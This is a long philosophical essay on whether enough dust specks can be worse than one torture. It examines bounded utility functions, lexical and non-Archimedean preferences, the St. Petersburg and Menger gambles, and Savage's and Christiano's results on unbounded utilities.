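A function with limits on both sides can't avoid the dependence. Let $u(W)$ be the utility of a total welfare of $W$, and suppose that adding any fixed amount $Z$ of distant welfare never changes the ranking of prospects. Then $u(W)$ and $u(W+Z)$ represent the same preferences, and two utility functions for the same preferences can differ only in zero and unit. So

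$$u(W+Z) = a\,u(W)+b$$

for some numbers $a$ and $b$ that depend on $Z$. The only increasing functions that satisfy this for every $Z$ are straight lines and exponential curves, and all of them are unbounded in at least one direction.

For example, let $u(W)$ be $W/(1+|W|)$, where $W$ is total welfare, so that utility lies between −1 and 1. The chooser can add one unit of welfare for certain or take a 50% chance of adding three. If the rest of the world has a total welfare of 0, the certain unit has a utility of 0.5 and the gamble has an expected utility of 0.375, so she takes the certain unit. If distant misery makes the rest of the world's total −10, the certain unit has a utility of −0.9 and the gamble has an expected utility of about −0.892, so she takes the gamble.

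### Replies to the Egyptian objection

Defenders of limits can point out that nobody can ignore unaffected events in every choice. Jeffrey Russell compares the strongest form of the separability principle with stochastic dominance. Under this form of separability, adding the same events to two options never changes their ranking, even when chance determines those events. Under stochastic dominance, one option is better than another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value and a higher chance of reaching some. As Wilkinson presents the result, the two principles contradict each other if betterness is transitive.

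Half of the proof shows why limits conflict with separability. Suppose one option gives a 50% chance of an enormous benefit, and another gives a 1% chance, in different circumstances, of a moderately large benefit. The first is obviously better. Now suppose that, whichever option is chosen, the circumstances that could bring the enormous benefit also brought a moderately large benefit to people on the Nile long ago. The first option then gives a 50% chance of both benefits together, and the second gives a 51% chance of a moderately large one. If the moderate benefit is already close to the limit, the extra 1% chance of it is worth more than the 50% chance of adding the enormous benefit, and the ranking reverses. Someone who insists on separability must therefore reject limits of this kind. The other half uses gambles with infinitely many possible outcomes to show that rejecting these limits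 also leads to violations of separability.

Wilkinson responds by restricting the principle to cases where the added events are probabilistically independent of the options, meaning that learning about one gives no information about the other. What happened in Egypt usually is independent of what we do today, and Russell's contradiction no longer arises. But the weaker principle still counts against limits. Take a sure gain and a gamble with a small chance of a much larger gain, and add independent uncertainty about the value of events elsewhere. If that uncertainty is spread widely enough, the gamble is at least as likely as the sure gain to reach any given total, and more likely to reach some. Stochastic dominance then favours the gamble, and separability requires favouring it without the background uncertainty too. The argument works however small the chance is, provided the gain is large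 enough, whereas with a limit no gain can make up for a sufficiently small chance.

It is harder to say why we should accept the weaker principle after giving up the stronger one. Wilkinson rejects a justification based on risk aversion, because the weaker principle leads to almost complete risk neutrality. A more promising idea is that, whatever happened in Egypt, we face the same two options with a constant added to both. But the two sides dispute whether adding a constant can change the ranking, and a chooser whose utility function has upper and lower limits thinks that it can. Wilkinson also argues that we should respect our intuitions about Egypt in as many cases as consistency allows. This seems the better argument, and it counts against limits without refuting them.

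Another reply is that the dependence hardly matters in a large world. With the function $W/(1+|W|)$ and a distant total of plus or minus a million units, the chooser takes the 50% chance of three units, as would anyone who maximised the expected sum. She needn't know whether the distant total is one million or two. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* contains similar results for rankings of populations. The reply doesn't help the chooser who has a limit on specks and adds the torture separately, because a large number of distant specks makes Ann's speck almost worthless compared with the torture.

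A defender could instead apply the limit only to what each choice changes. Distant people then no longer affect the calculation, but the total depends on how we divide up our choices. A single decision to put specks in 10,000 eyes lowers utility by 0.99995, while a thousand decisions that each put specks in ten eyes lower it by a total of 9.96, though the result is the same. That arbitrariness seems worse than letting facts about Egypt slightly affect our choices.

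### Revised values in finite cases

Many decision theorists adopt limits to avoid trouble with infinite expected values. Ord (2025), in *Evaluating the Infinite*, objects that this forces us to change our values "even in finite cases". We could no longer think, for example, that creating an additional happy life with a given utility always has the same positive value, however many such lives there would be otherwise. Ord's main aim is to evaluate infinite prospects directly, which would remove one motive for the limit. (Kosonen argues that there is another, because standard axioms for expected utility require bounded utilities.)

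How strong the objection is depends on what "value" means. Ord treats utility as a quantity that has a natural zero and that we can compare between people, and he sometimes uses "value" as a synonym. If goodness has its own scale, separate from choices under risk, each life can add the same amount of goodness even though the chooser's utilities have a limit. The logarithmic scale for specks works this way. The chooser keeps her values about outcomes, and the limit affects only how she treats risks. But she then faces Kosonen's problem of preferring prospects that are worse for people.

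Not everyone thinks there is such a scale. Beckstead and Thomas cite the philosopher John Broome, who considers the question "how much better?" ambiguous at best. On one such view, expected value theory itself defines how much better one outcome is than another. A bounded utility function then means that later lives actually add less value than earlier ones, and Ord's objection applies in full.

Even so, the revision can be very small at ordinary scales. On the corrected figures from the comment about dols, the torture is about 4 × 10^15 times as bad as a speck. Someone who limits the total badness of specks to 10^15 times that of one speck would therefore spare the torture victim, however many people got specks. They would count a speck for each of eight billion people as only about four millionths less bad than ordinary multiplication implies. They would still accept a 20% chance of the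 torture to prevent specks in enough eyes.

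## Harms that no number of smaller harms can equal

Someone who adds up harms without limit can keep multiplication and still think that no number of dust specks is as bad as one torture, if she gives up the Archimedean property.

### Measuring headaches in specks

An ordered group is Archimedean if enough copies of any positive amount add up to more than any other amount. In 1901 Otto Hölder proved that the elements of every such group can be matched one-to-one with a set of real numbers in a way that preserves addition and order. Pedersen and Alexander call his theorem a cornerstone of modern measurement theory.

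The proof works by measuring one amount in units of another, without using probability. To measure a headache in specks, we find the largest number of specks that is no worse than one headache. Suppose that number is 33, and that it is 333 for ten headaches and 3,333 for a hundred. Dividing by the number of headaches gives 33, 33.3 and 33.33, which approach a real number, 33⅓. This is the headache's badness in specks. Using a different unit would multiply every measurement by the same factor.

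Each step has a largest number only because enough specks are always worse than the headaches. If no number of specks is worse than fifty years of torture, the first step has no largest number, so the method fails there.

### Pairs of numbers

The lexical pairs from the earlier sections, in which we compare torture first and specks second, show what such a view looks like. Multiplying one speck by $N$ gives

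$$N \times (0,-1) = (0,-N).$$

Multiplying the utility of one speck, $(0,-1)$, by $N$ gives $(0,-N)$. This works for every $N$, including 3^^^3 and Graham's number, but the result is never as bad as one torture, $(-1,0)$. Utilities can also be multiplied by probabilities, so a 50% chance of a speck is $(0,-0.5)$. The pairs form an ordered vector space that lacks the Archimedean property.

If each further torture adds another 10, the chooser who limited the disutility of specks to 1 and added 10 for a torture ranks outcomes in the same way as someone who averages the pairs. Both always prefer fewer tortures and, when the number of tortures is the same, fewer specks. They differ only about risk. The first would accept a 5% chance of torture to avoid 693 specks, while the second would not accept any chance of torture to avoid any number of specks.

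Once we include chances of torture, we can't assign each pair a single real number so that better pairs always get higher numbers. Suppose we could. For each chance $p$ of torture, the pair $(-p,0)$ is better than $(-p,-1)$, so its number is higher, and there is a fraction between the two numbers. The gaps for different values of $p$ don't overlap, so each contains a different fraction. But this is impossible, because there are more real numbers between 0 and 1 than there are fractions.

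### Expected utility without continuity

In 1954 Melvin Hausner published a version of expected utility theory that doesn't need the continuity axiom. As Shakerinava and colleagues state his theorem, a preference is complete, transitive and independent exactly when we can give each outcome a list of numbers, average each entry separately, and rank prospects by comparing the averages lexically, so that a later entry matters only when all the earlier ones tie. If the preference is also continuous, one entry is enough.

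Take a prospect with a 1% chance of torture and a 99% chance of ten specks. Its value is

$$0.01\times(-1,0)+0.99\times(0,-10)=(-0.01,-9.9).$$

It is worse than a 1% chance of torture and otherwise nothing, which has the value $(-0.01,0)$, but better than a 1.1% chance of torture and otherwise nothing.

The list can be infinitely long, but it is finite if the space of prospects has finitely many dimensions, as it does when there are finitely many outcomes (Nakamura 2000, *Lexicographic Quasilinear Utility*). *Non-Archimedean Preferences Over Countable Lotteries* (Russell 2020) proves a similar theorem for lotteries with infinitely many outcomes, using lists of bounded real numbers.

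Lexical utilities need not involve anything terrible. In one of Nakamura's examples, an investor always prefers the gamble with the higher average return or, if the averages are equal, the one with the smaller variance. This investor prefers \$50 for certain to a coin toss between \$0 and \$100, but would take the coin toss if it paid \$100.02 instead of \$100. The utility list $(x,-x^2)$ for an amount $x$ represents these preferences, since for equal averages a smaller variance means a smaller average of $x^2$.

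We can choose the zero and the unit of ordinary utilities freely. With lexical utilities, we can also add any multiple of the first entry to the second. If we add five times the first entry, the torture changes from $(-1,0)$ to $(-1,-5)$ and the speck remains $(0,-1)$. The ranking stays the same, because the second entry matters only when the first entries are equal, and then both second entries have changed by the same amount. Two specks are still twice as bad as one, but the utilities don't determine how many times as bad as a speck a torture is.

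### Hahn's theorem

Hans Hahn extended Hölder's theorem to ordered groups without the Archimedean property. Two harms are comparable in size if enough copies of either would exceed the other, and this relation sorts harms into classes. Specks and headaches might belong to one class and torture to another. Hahn proved that we can represent each amount by a list of real numbers, one for each class, so that adding amounts means adding their lists, and the larger amount is the one with the larger number in the gravest class where the lists differ. There may be infinitely many classes, so the theorem also restricts which entries can be nonzero, to ensure that any two different lists have a first place where they differ. If there is only one class, the result reduces to Hölder's theorem. Fishburn's *A Study of Lexicographic Expected Utility* (1971) derives the levels of Hausner's lists in a similar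 way, by sorting the intervals between prospects into classes.

Hahn's theorem implies that if someone who adds harms can rank any two totals, and adding the same harm to both never changes their ranking, then she has either a single real-number scale or a lexical list.

### What a field adds

Pedersen and Alexander strengthen Hahn's theorem by placing the lists in an ordered field that contains the real numbers. Let $\epsilon$ be a positive infinitesimal, and let the torture have the value −1 and a speck the value $-\epsilon$. The pair $(a,b)$ becomes $a+b\epsilon$, and we can now multiply two values:

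$$(a+b\epsilon)(c+d\epsilon)=ac+(ad+bc)\epsilon+bd\,\epsilon^2.$$

The last term needs a third entry, because $\epsilon^2$ is infinitesimal even compared with $\epsilon$. Multiplying again produces $\epsilon^3$, and division produces $1/\epsilon$, which is infinitely large. So the field contains series of powers of $\epsilon$, and we compare two series by their coefficients at the first power where they differ.

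Their theorem about preferences uses a condition called coherence, which goes back to the statistician Bruno de Finetti. A chooser's preferences are incoherent if exchanges she is willing to make, scaled up or down, add up to a clear loss. For example, it is incoherent to give up a guaranteed dollar for nothing. If she can rank every gamble in a suitable collection, her preferences are coherent exactly when an expectation with values in such a field represents them. If her preferences are coherent but leave some gambles unranked, she can always rank the rest and remain coherent.

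The payoffs of the gambles in this theorem are real numbers, so the infinitesimals come in as probabilities. Suppose a spinner can stop at any of infinitely many points on a circle, all equally likely. With real numbers, each point has a probability of zero, and a bet on one point is worth nothing. In the larger field, the probability can be a positive infinitesimal $\epsilon$, which makes the bet worth slightly more than nothing. The probability that two independent spinners both stop at chosen points is $\epsilon^2$. We need a field so that we can multiply these infinitesimals.

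Multiplication is less useful for the utilities themselves. In the field, the torture is $1/\epsilon$ times as bad as a speck. Adding five times the first entry to the second here too changes the torture's value to $-1-5\epsilon$ and the ratio to $1/\epsilon+5$, but leaves the ranking of all prospects with ordinary probabilities the same. The ratio would be meaningful only if the chooser also compared specks with infinitesimal chances of torture.

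### One infinite value

One proposal in the early threads was to give torture a utility of minus infinity, but then multiplying utility by probability can't distinguish a small risk of torture from a large one. Any positive probability times minus infinity is minus infinity, so a 1% chance of torture is exactly as bad as a 99% chance.

Pascal's wager has the same problem. Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century mathematician, argued that we should wager on God's existence by trying to believe, because the probability that God exists is not zero and the reward if he does is infinite. The philosopher Alan Hájek objected that other strategies also have infinite expected utility. If we toss a coin and wager on God only if it lands heads, our expected utility is half of infinity, which is still infinite. The same is true if we wager only if we win a lottery. Hájek added that almost anything we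 do has some chance of ending with our wagering on God, so nearly every action has the same infinite expected utility, and the argument gives us no reason to choose the wager over the others.

With lexical pairs, different chances of salvation no longer have equal value. If salvation is $(1,0)$, then wagering on God with a probability $p$ of success is worth $(p,0)$, and tossing a coin to decide whether to wager is worth $(p/2,0)$. Hájek objected that repairs of this kind don't fit Pascal's theology, because they allow something better than salvation, such as salvation plus a small earthly pleasure. His objection doesn't apply to torture, since torture and a speck together are worse than torture alone.

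### Tiny risks of torture

Lexical pairs rank chances of torture correctly, but they also rank any chance of torture, however small, as worse than any number of specks. A chance $p$ of torture is worth $(-p,0)$, which is worse than $(0,-N)$, the value of $N$ specks, for every positive $p$ and every $N$. So a one in Graham's number chance that one person is tortured counts as worse than a speck in each of 3^^^3 eyes.

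If death or serious injury also belongs in the first entry, the chooser should never drive anywhere for pleasure. The philosopher Alastair Norcross pointed out that we could save lives by lowering speed limits further, but we choose not to, mainly for convenience.

*VNM expected utility theory*, a LessWrong post, defends lexical preferences with a milder example. A person may, without being irrational, prefer green socks to red ones but be unwilling to give up any chance of immortality to get them. The post suggests two utility functions, one for important matters and one for small ones, using the second only to break ties. Exact ties are rare, according to the post. Unless the chooser knows that she can't tell which option gives the better chance of immortality, she should keep thinking about that and ignore the colour of the socks. The most plausible exception its author can think of is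 bidding in one of two online sock auctions when time is about to run out.

In practice, someone with lexical preferences would act almost as if specks didn't matter, although she thinks they are bad. Specks could affect her choice only when her options were tied on the risk of torture. Such ties may be common, because in most small choices we have no evidence that either option makes torture more likely, but any such evidence would break them. Even a weak reason to think that one breakfast cereal slightly raises the risk of torture somewhere would outweigh every difference in taste.

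Bentham's Bulldog repeats an argument by the philosopher Michael Huemer that uses this problem to argue that the specks are worse. Suppose we can either spare everyone on Earth a stubbed toe or have a one in Rayo's number chance of saving one person from torture. (Rayo's number is far larger than Graham's number.) Sparing the toes seems clearly better. Now suppose that Rayo's number of distant galaxies each face the same choice, with independent chances. If what happens in other galaxies doesn't affect which option is better in each, then sparing the toes is better in all of them. But if every galaxy takes the chance of preventing torture, they save one person on average, with about a 63% chance of saving at least one. So preventing enough stubbed toes is better than preventing one torture on average.

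Someone with lexical preferences rejects the first step and takes the tiny chance of preventing torture. Someone whose utility function limits how bad stubbed toes can be in total can accept the first step, but then has to deny that we can judge each galaxy separately.

We may sometimes want to give one risk absolute priority. Shakerinava and colleagues, who have AI safety in mind, take it as an axiom that any chance of one unsafe outcome makes a prospect worse than every safe prospect. If continuity holds among the safe prospects and the other three axioms hold for all prospects, the unsafe outcome has the value $(-1,0)$ and each safe outcome has a value $(0,u)$. The chooser therefore compares prospects first by their probability of safety and then by their expected utility. *Elementary non-Archimedean utility theory* contains an earlier theorem of this kind, in which continuity holds only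 on part of the domain.

Shakerinava and colleagues extend the result to sequences of decisions, assuming that past events don't affect how the chooser ranks future ones. With a finite number of states and enough discounting of the future, some fixed rule for choosing an action in each state is best from every starting point. If the designer instead set a maximum acceptable risk and maximised reward within it, the best policy might need to choose actions at random and might depend on the starting state. They acknowledge that lexical goals suit only cases where we can't trade one goal for another, which may be uncommon in practice. Their theorem has only one level of unsafety, so it can't represent two tortures as worse than one.

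### A chain of milder harms

Torture and a speck are so different that it seems natural to put them in separate entries, but it is hard to say where between them one entry ends and the other begins. Norcross and the philosopher Larry Temkin both discussed this problem in the 1990s. Norcross accepted that enough headaches can be worse than a death, while Temkin questioned whether "worse than" is transitive.

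Bentham's Bulldog restates the argument with hot water. Boiling one person in water at 200 degrees, presumably Fahrenheit, is torture. Boiling 100 people at 199.99 degrees seems worse, and boiling 10,000 at 199.98 seems worse still. If we continue until the water is merely uncomfortable, we reach an outcome that is worse than the torture. Stopping at 110 degrees would take 9,000 steps and $10^{18{,}000}$ people, far fewer than 3^^^3.

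The argument has two premises. The first is that making a harm very slightly milder, while inflicting it on many times more people, makes things worse. The second is transitivity. Together they show that a lexical view must have a sharp break somewhere in the chain. Suppose that at each link, enough copies of the milder harm are worse than one copy of the graver harm, and call the number needed at link $i$ $k_i$. If harms add up, then

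$$k_1\times k_2\times\dots\times k_{9{,}000}$$

copies of the last harm are worse than one copy of the first. A lexical view denies this, so at some link no number of the milder harms can be enough. In terms of Hahn's theorem, a chain that starts in one class and ends in another has to cross from class to class at some link.

The break must also be sharp if harms add up. Suppose no number of the milder harms is worse than 1,000 of the graver ones. Then no number of them is worse than one of the graver harms, because if $n$ of them were, 1,000$n$ would be worse than 1,000 of the graver ones. So a single boiling at the higher temperature must be at least as bad as any number of boilings a hundredth of a degree cooler.

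Changing the duration as well makes the break even harder to believe in. Suppose the break comes at a certain intensity of pain, which each person feels for ten minutes. Bentham's Bulldog imagines shortening the pain by one second while inflicting it on 100,000 times as many people, and repeating this until the pain lasts only a second. He then replaces each one-second pain with a ten-minute pain that is slightly less intense. Every step seems to make things worse. Someone who believes in the break must say either that shortening a pain by a second can matter more than any number of extra victims, or that a slight drop in intensity can matter more than making the pain last 600 times as long.

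Temkin avoids this conclusion by denying transitivity. In his view, each step makes things worse, but the specks at the end are still better than the torture at the beginning. One objection is that a person with such preferences can lose money for nothing. If he starts with the specks, he would pay a penny for each step back along the chain until he reaches the torture. He would then pay another penny to exchange the torture for the specks, which leaves him where he started but about \$90 poorer. People who reject transitivity can avoid this by refusing some of the trades, but Bentham's Bulldog replies that whether a trade is worth making would then have to depend on past trades or future opportunities.

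He also argues that rejecting transitivity means giving up a plausible principle about combining things. Suppose A is better than B, B is better than C, and C is better than A, and the three don't affect each other. Then A and B together are better than B and C together, because A is better than B and B is better than C. But B and C together are also better than A and B together, because C is better than A and both pairs contain B.

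The philosopher Theron Pummer pointed out that denying transitivity doesn't remove the sharp break. For each temperature, we can ask whether putting enough people in water at that temperature would be worse than the original torture. At 199.99 degrees the answer is yes, and for lukewarm water Temkin's defender says no. So somewhere in between, a difference of a hundredth of a degree must change the answer. This argument doesn't use transitivity, because it compares every harm directly with the torture.

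### Vague boundaries and thresholds in the brain

A defender of the lexical view can say that the break is vague. Removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else, but we can still tell heaps from single grains. Similarly, we might be sure that 200 degrees is torture and 90 degrees is not, even if we can't name the temperature where torture begins.

Bentham's Bulldog answers that it can't be vague whether something is infinitely bad. That is too quick, because the defender may think only that no number of lesser harms equals torture, not that torture is infinitely bad on any scale. But vagueness explains only why we can't find the boundary, not how so small a difference can matter so much. It doesn't matter whether 500 grains count as a heap, since 499 grains are almost the same thing. But in the chain, wherever we put the boundary, a difference of a hundredth of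 a degree across it outweighs any increase in the number of people harmed.

One reader of the essay thought that there is a sharp break in nature, because a speck activates nerve fibres for light touch, whereas torture activates pain fibres and then brain circuits that nothing milder engages. The reader compared this to light, where no quantity of radio waves can knock an electron loose as a single gamma ray can. The comparison shows that a small difference in a cause can decide whether an effect happens at all. The reader's view would be stronger if crossing a threshold in the brain changed mild discomfort into agony. But then the experiences on either side would feel very different, and we could fill the gap with intermediate pains, if such pains are possible. If they aren't, the chain argument fails for creatures like us. It seems unlikely that human pain has a gap that wide, since people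 report pains of every intensity from a slight sting to agony.

### No common scale

The defender can also give up completeness and say that torture and very large numbers of specks aren't on a common scale. On this view, neither outcome is worse than the other, and they aren't equally bad either.

McCarthy and colleagues describe a way to model this using many scales at once, where one outcome counts as at least as good as another only if it is at least as good on every scale. Suppose we have one scale for every whole number $k$ from 1,000 upwards, and on each scale a torture is as bad as $k$ specks. Then one torture is worse than 500 specks on every scale. But 5,000 specks are worse than the torture when $k$ is 1,000, and less bad when $k$ is 6,000, so the two have no ranking. However many specks we add, the torture is still worse on some scale, so the specks never outweigh it. Beyond 1,000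 specks, though, the torture no longer outweighs the specks either.

This avoids saying that a single boiling is worse than any number of slightly cooler ones, but the gap in the ranking must start somewhere in the chain. If at each link enough of the milder harms were worse than any given number of the graver ones, transitivity would again make enough specks worse than the torture. In *A Dilemma for Lexical and Archimedean Views in Population Axiology*, Thornley presents the choice for good lives, where either some good life is better than any number of slightly worse lives or the ranking is radically incomplete. Thornley notes that one might find both options worse than accepting that quantity can always make up for quality.

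The incomplete ranking also doesn't support the original judgment, because most people who choose the specks think the torture is worse, not that the two outcomes can't be compared.

### Lexical views about whole lives

Lexical views have attracted philosophers who study the value of populations because they avoid what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, the claim that for any number of excellent lives, some number of lives barely worth living would be better. *The repugnant conclusion can be avoided with moral intuitions intact* uses orderings without the Archimedean property to avoid it, and argues that the usual form of expected utility theory doesn't generally suit such orderings. Hausner's theorem shows how much of the theory still holds if the ranking is complete and satisfies the independence axiom.

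Baker (2025), in *Non-Archimedean population axiologies*, argues that lexical views have serious drawbacks even without risk. He uses four kinds of life: heavenly, barely good, barely bad and hellish. He assumes that good lives improve a population, bad lives make it worse, unaffected people don't affect the ranking, and "better than" is transitive. Given these assumptions, lexical views differ over which lives matter more than any number of ordinary ones. We can model this by letting those lives change the first entry of a pair, while all other lives change only the second.

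| View | Lives that change the first entry | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Rosy View | heavenly | enough heavenly lives make a population good, however many hellish lives it contains |
| Somber View | hellish | a population with one hellish life is never good, however many heavenly lives it contains |
| Heavy Tails | heavenly and hellish | a population with one heavenly life is never bad, however many barely bad lives it contains |

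On the Rosy View, for example, one heavenly life and $N$ hellish lives have a value such as $(1,-1{,}000N)$, which is better than an empty population's $(0,0)$. Baker considers this absurd. He finds the Somber View more plausible at first, since enough extreme suffering might make any outcome bad. But the future will probably contain some hellish lives, so combining the view with expected values implies that painless extinction now would be better than letting history continue. He thinks Heavy Tails is the most plausible of the lexical views, although a population of one heavenly life and ten trillion barely bad ones seems bad overall.

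A defender can avoid some of these results by claiming that no number of barely good lives can make up for one barely bad life. Baker finds this arbitrary, because the defender also holds that each barely good life makes the world better.

Someone who thinks that torture is worse than any number of specks can't accept the Rosy View, because on that view enough slight harms outweigh a terrible one. The Somber View and Heavy Tails both support the judgment about torture, but they also imply a sharp break between neighbouring lives in a chain of bad lives. Baker builds such a chain from lives of constant pain, in which each life is half a second shorter or very slightly less painful than the one before. Somewhere in the chain, ten billion lives at one step would be no worse than a single life at the step before. This seems harder to accept than the conclusion that enough specks are worse than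 a torture, because we can picture the two neighbouring lives, while nobody can picture 3^^^3 people.

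## Unbounded utilities and gambles with infinitely many outcomes

Someone who adds up specks without limit has a utility function with no lower bound. The four axioms of expected utility allow this as long as each prospect has finitely many possible outcomes. Problems arise when a single prospect has infinitely many.

### Finitely many outcomes

Let $N$ specks have a utility of $-N$, for every whole number $N$, and rank prospects with finitely many outcomes by expected utility. Each expected utility is a finite sum of real numbers, so the ranking is complete and transitive. Mixing two prospects with the same third one shrinks the gap between their expected utilities but doesn't reverse it, so independence holds. Continuity holds too. For example, if three prospects have expected utilities of −1, −5 and −10^100, there is a chance of the worst, about 4 in 10^100, at which mixing it with the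 best gives exactly −5.

This chooser's decisions show that her utilities have no limit. For every number of specks, she treats a 50% chance of some larger number as worse than the smaller number for certain. She couldn't do this if her utilities had a limit, because nothing can be more than twice as bad as a harm that has passed half the limit.

Prospects with infinitely many outcomes are easy to describe. Suppose we toss a fair coin until it lands heads. If this takes one toss, 2 people get a speck, if it takes two tosses, 4 people do, and if it takes $n$ tosses, $2^n$ people do. The expected number of specks is

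$$\tfrac12\times 2+\tfrac14\times 4+\tfrac18\times 8+\dots=1+1+1+\dots,$$

which is larger than any finite number. If the chooser applies expected utility here too, she has to consider this game worse than a certainty of fifty years of torture, although the chance that it gives specks to more than 10^16 people is only about 1 in 9 × 10^15.

### The St. Petersburg gamble

The original version of this game paid money. Peters (2010), in *The time resolution of the St. Petersburg paradox*, traces it to a letter the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli wrote in 1713. The game pays \$1 if the first toss lands heads, \$2 if the first heads comes on the second toss, \$4 if it comes on the third, and so on. Each possible length of the game adds 50 cents to the expected payout, so the total is infinite, yet few people would pay more than \$10 for a ticket.

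The mathematician Gabriel Cramer pointed out that nobody could pay the larger prizes. Without the prizes above a billion dollars, the expected payout is only \$15. But Cramer and Daniel Bernoulli, Nicolaus's cousin, also had a solution that would work even if all the prizes could be paid. They replaced the prizes with their utilities, which grow more slowly. Cramer used the square root of a person's wealth, and Bernoulli used the logarithm, because he thought the utility of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to the wealth one already has. With logarithmic utility, a free ticket is as good as a gift of \$2 to someone who owns nothing, about \$3 to someone who owns \$10, and about \$6 to someone who owns \$1,000.

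### Menger's gamble

In 1934 the mathematician Karl Menger showed that faster-growing prizes bring the problem back. Suppose a player with wealth $W$ receives $We^{2^n}-W$ if the first heads comes on toss $n$, which has probability $1/2^n$. If she plays for free, she ends up with $We^{2^n}$, and her utility, the logarithm of her wealth, rises by $2^n$. Her expected gain in utility is therefore again 1 + 1 + 1 + ….

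The same can be done to any utility function with no upper limit. The economist Kenneth Arrow's general recipe is to find, for each $n$, a prize with a utility of $2^n$ and offer it with probability $1/2^n$. This can't happen with a bounded function, because an average of numbers below $B$ can't exceed $B$. Menger concluded that utilities must be bounded, and leading economists, including Arrow and Paul Samuelson, accepted his argument.

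The physicist Ole Peters thinks that they were wrong. His own solution to the original game doesn't use utility. He imagines a player who meets such games again and again and reinvests her winnings, so that each round multiplies her wealth by some factor. Her long-run rate of growth is then the average logarithm of these factors. For a ticket that costs $c$, this gives

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\frac{1}{2^n}\ln\left(\frac{W-c+2^{n-1}}{W}\right),$$

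which is also the expected change in Bernoulli's logarithmic utility. For Peters, the logarithm comes from the arithmetic of repeated growth and doesn't measure how much anyone enjoys money.

Peters (2011) accuses Menger of leaving out the ticket price. The smallest prize in Menger's game is about 6.4 times the player's wealth, so a player who pays everything she owns for a ticket still can't lose. If she pays more than about 7.4 times her wealth, presumably by borrowing, she has a 50% chance of bankruptcy. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so neither logarithmic utility nor the growth rate gives her a reason to pay that much. She should therefore refuse to play at some finite price.

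Peters is right about the price, but it is finite only because the logarithm makes bankruptcy infinitely bad. At every lower price, the expected utility is still infinite, and so is his growth rate. By this standard, paying 7.38 times her wealth is no worse than getting the ticket free, although it gives her a 50% chance of being left with less than 1% of what she had. Peters admits it would be naive to follow the rule here, since nobody gets to play Menger's game repeatedly. Cramer's square root doesn't make bankruptcy infinitely bad, so with prizes of $4^n$ dollars, someone who follows it should give up her whole fortune for a single ticket. Peters's growth rate also doesn't apply to someone choosing how many people should get specks, because she isn't reinvesting anything. Menger is still right on the basic point that any utility function without an upper limit gives some gamble an infinite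 expected utility.

From here on, "the St. Petersburg gamble" means the version in utilities, which gives an outcome with utility $2^n$ with probability $1/2^n$.

### Savage's seventh postulate

Gambles with infinite expected utility are a problem for the expected utility formula, and they can also make a chooser's preferences contradict one another. This happens under one set of axioms, which the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954. Savage derived both probabilities and utilities from a chooser's ranking of acts, where each act leads to a definite outcome in every possible state of the world. His first six postulates are enough for acts with finitely many outcomes, and he added a seventh, P7, for the rest.

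Under P7, if a chooser finds an act $f$ at least as good as getting each possible outcome of another act $g$ for certain, then $f$ is at least as good as $g$. Likewise, if every one of those outcomes is at least as good as $f$, then $g$ is at least as good as $f$. Both conditions also apply when we compare the acts only in the states where a given event happens.

Fishburn proved in 1970 that the seven postulates together imply bounded utility. We can see why by supposing that utilities have no upper limit, so that an act $S$ can serve as the St. Petersburg gamble.

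1. Let $S_n$ be the same as $S$, except that it pays nothing if the first $n$ tosses all land tails. In those states every prize of $S$ is better than nothing, so by P7 $S$ is at least as good as $S_n$.
2. The expected utility of $S_n$ is $n$. So $S$ is better than any outcome with a utility below $n$. Since $n$ can be as large as we like, $S$ is better than every outcome.
3. Let $S^+$ be the same as $S$, except that heads on the first toss gives a utility of 4 instead of 2. $S^+$ is better than $S$, because it is better if the first toss lands heads and the same otherwise.
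4. But $S$ is better than every outcome $S^+$ could lead to. By P7, $S$ is at least as good as $S^+$, which contradicts step 3.

Savage didn't require probabilities to be countably additive. Countable additivity requires the chance of getting one of infinitely many exclusive results, taken in a sequence, to equal the sum of their separate chances. Liu (2019), in *Countable additivity, idealization, and conceptual realism*, finds Savage's reason for omitting this requirement inconclusive. The contradiction follows with or without it, because the proof adds only finitely many probabilities at a time.

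In 1993 the decision theorist Peter Wakker showed how to keep the rest of Savage's theory without its limit on utility. He replaced P7 with a condition called truncation-continuity. If $f$ is better than $g$, then $f$ must still be better after we lower all its prizes above some sufficiently high level to that level. A matching condition covers the worst outcomes of $g$. Wakker also had to drop Savage's requirement that the chooser rank every conceivable act, because $S^+$ is better than $S$, but $S^+$ with its prizes capped at any level has a finite expected utility and so is worse than $S$. His theory therefore covers acts with finite expected utilities, even if the utilities of their possible outcomes have no limit, but not the St. Petersburg gamble.

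### A prospect better than itself

In 2022 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, published a shorter proof that doesn't assume a utility function, completeness or even transitivity. It assumes only that no prospect is both better and worse than another, along with two other conditions.

One is that there are outcomes $X_1, X_2, X_3, \dots$, each more than twice as good as the one before, measured from the status quo $X_0$. In terms of preferences, a coin toss between $X_0$ and $X_1$ is better than $X_0$, a coin toss between $X_0$ and $X_2$ is better than $X_1$ for certain, and so on. The other is countable dominance, the principle that replacing each of infinitely many components of a mixture with a better one improves the mixture.

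Let $G$ be the prospect

$$G=\tfrac12X_0+\tfrac14X_1+\tfrac18X_2+\tfrac1{16}X_3+\dots$$

We now replace each component with a coin toss between the status quo and the next outcome on the list. The numbers in brackets are expected utilities for an example in which $X_0$ has utility 0 and the other outcomes have utilities 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on.

| Probability | Component of $G$ | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
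| 1/2 | $X_0$ (0) | $X_0$ or $X_1$ (0.5) |
| 1/4 | $X_1$ (1) | $X_0$ or $X_2$ (1.5) |
| 1/8 | $X_2$ (3) | $X_0$ or $X_3$ (4.5) |
| 1/16 | $X_3$ (9) | $X_0$ or $X_4$ (13.5) |

Every replacement is better than the original component, so by countable dominance the new mixture is better than $G$. Half of each row goes to $X_0$, so the chance of $X_0$ in the new mixture is 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + …, or 1/2. Each later outcome has half the chance of the one before it, so $X_1$ has a chance of 1/4, $X_2$ has a chance of 1/8, and so on. These are the same chances as in $G$, so the new mixture is $G$, and countable dominance implies that $G$ is better than itself.

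One reader objected that we can't safely rearrange an infinite series that doesn't converge. That applies to the expected utilities, but the proof never adds them up. It rearranges only probabilities, which are positive and add up to 1, so their order doesn't affect the sum.

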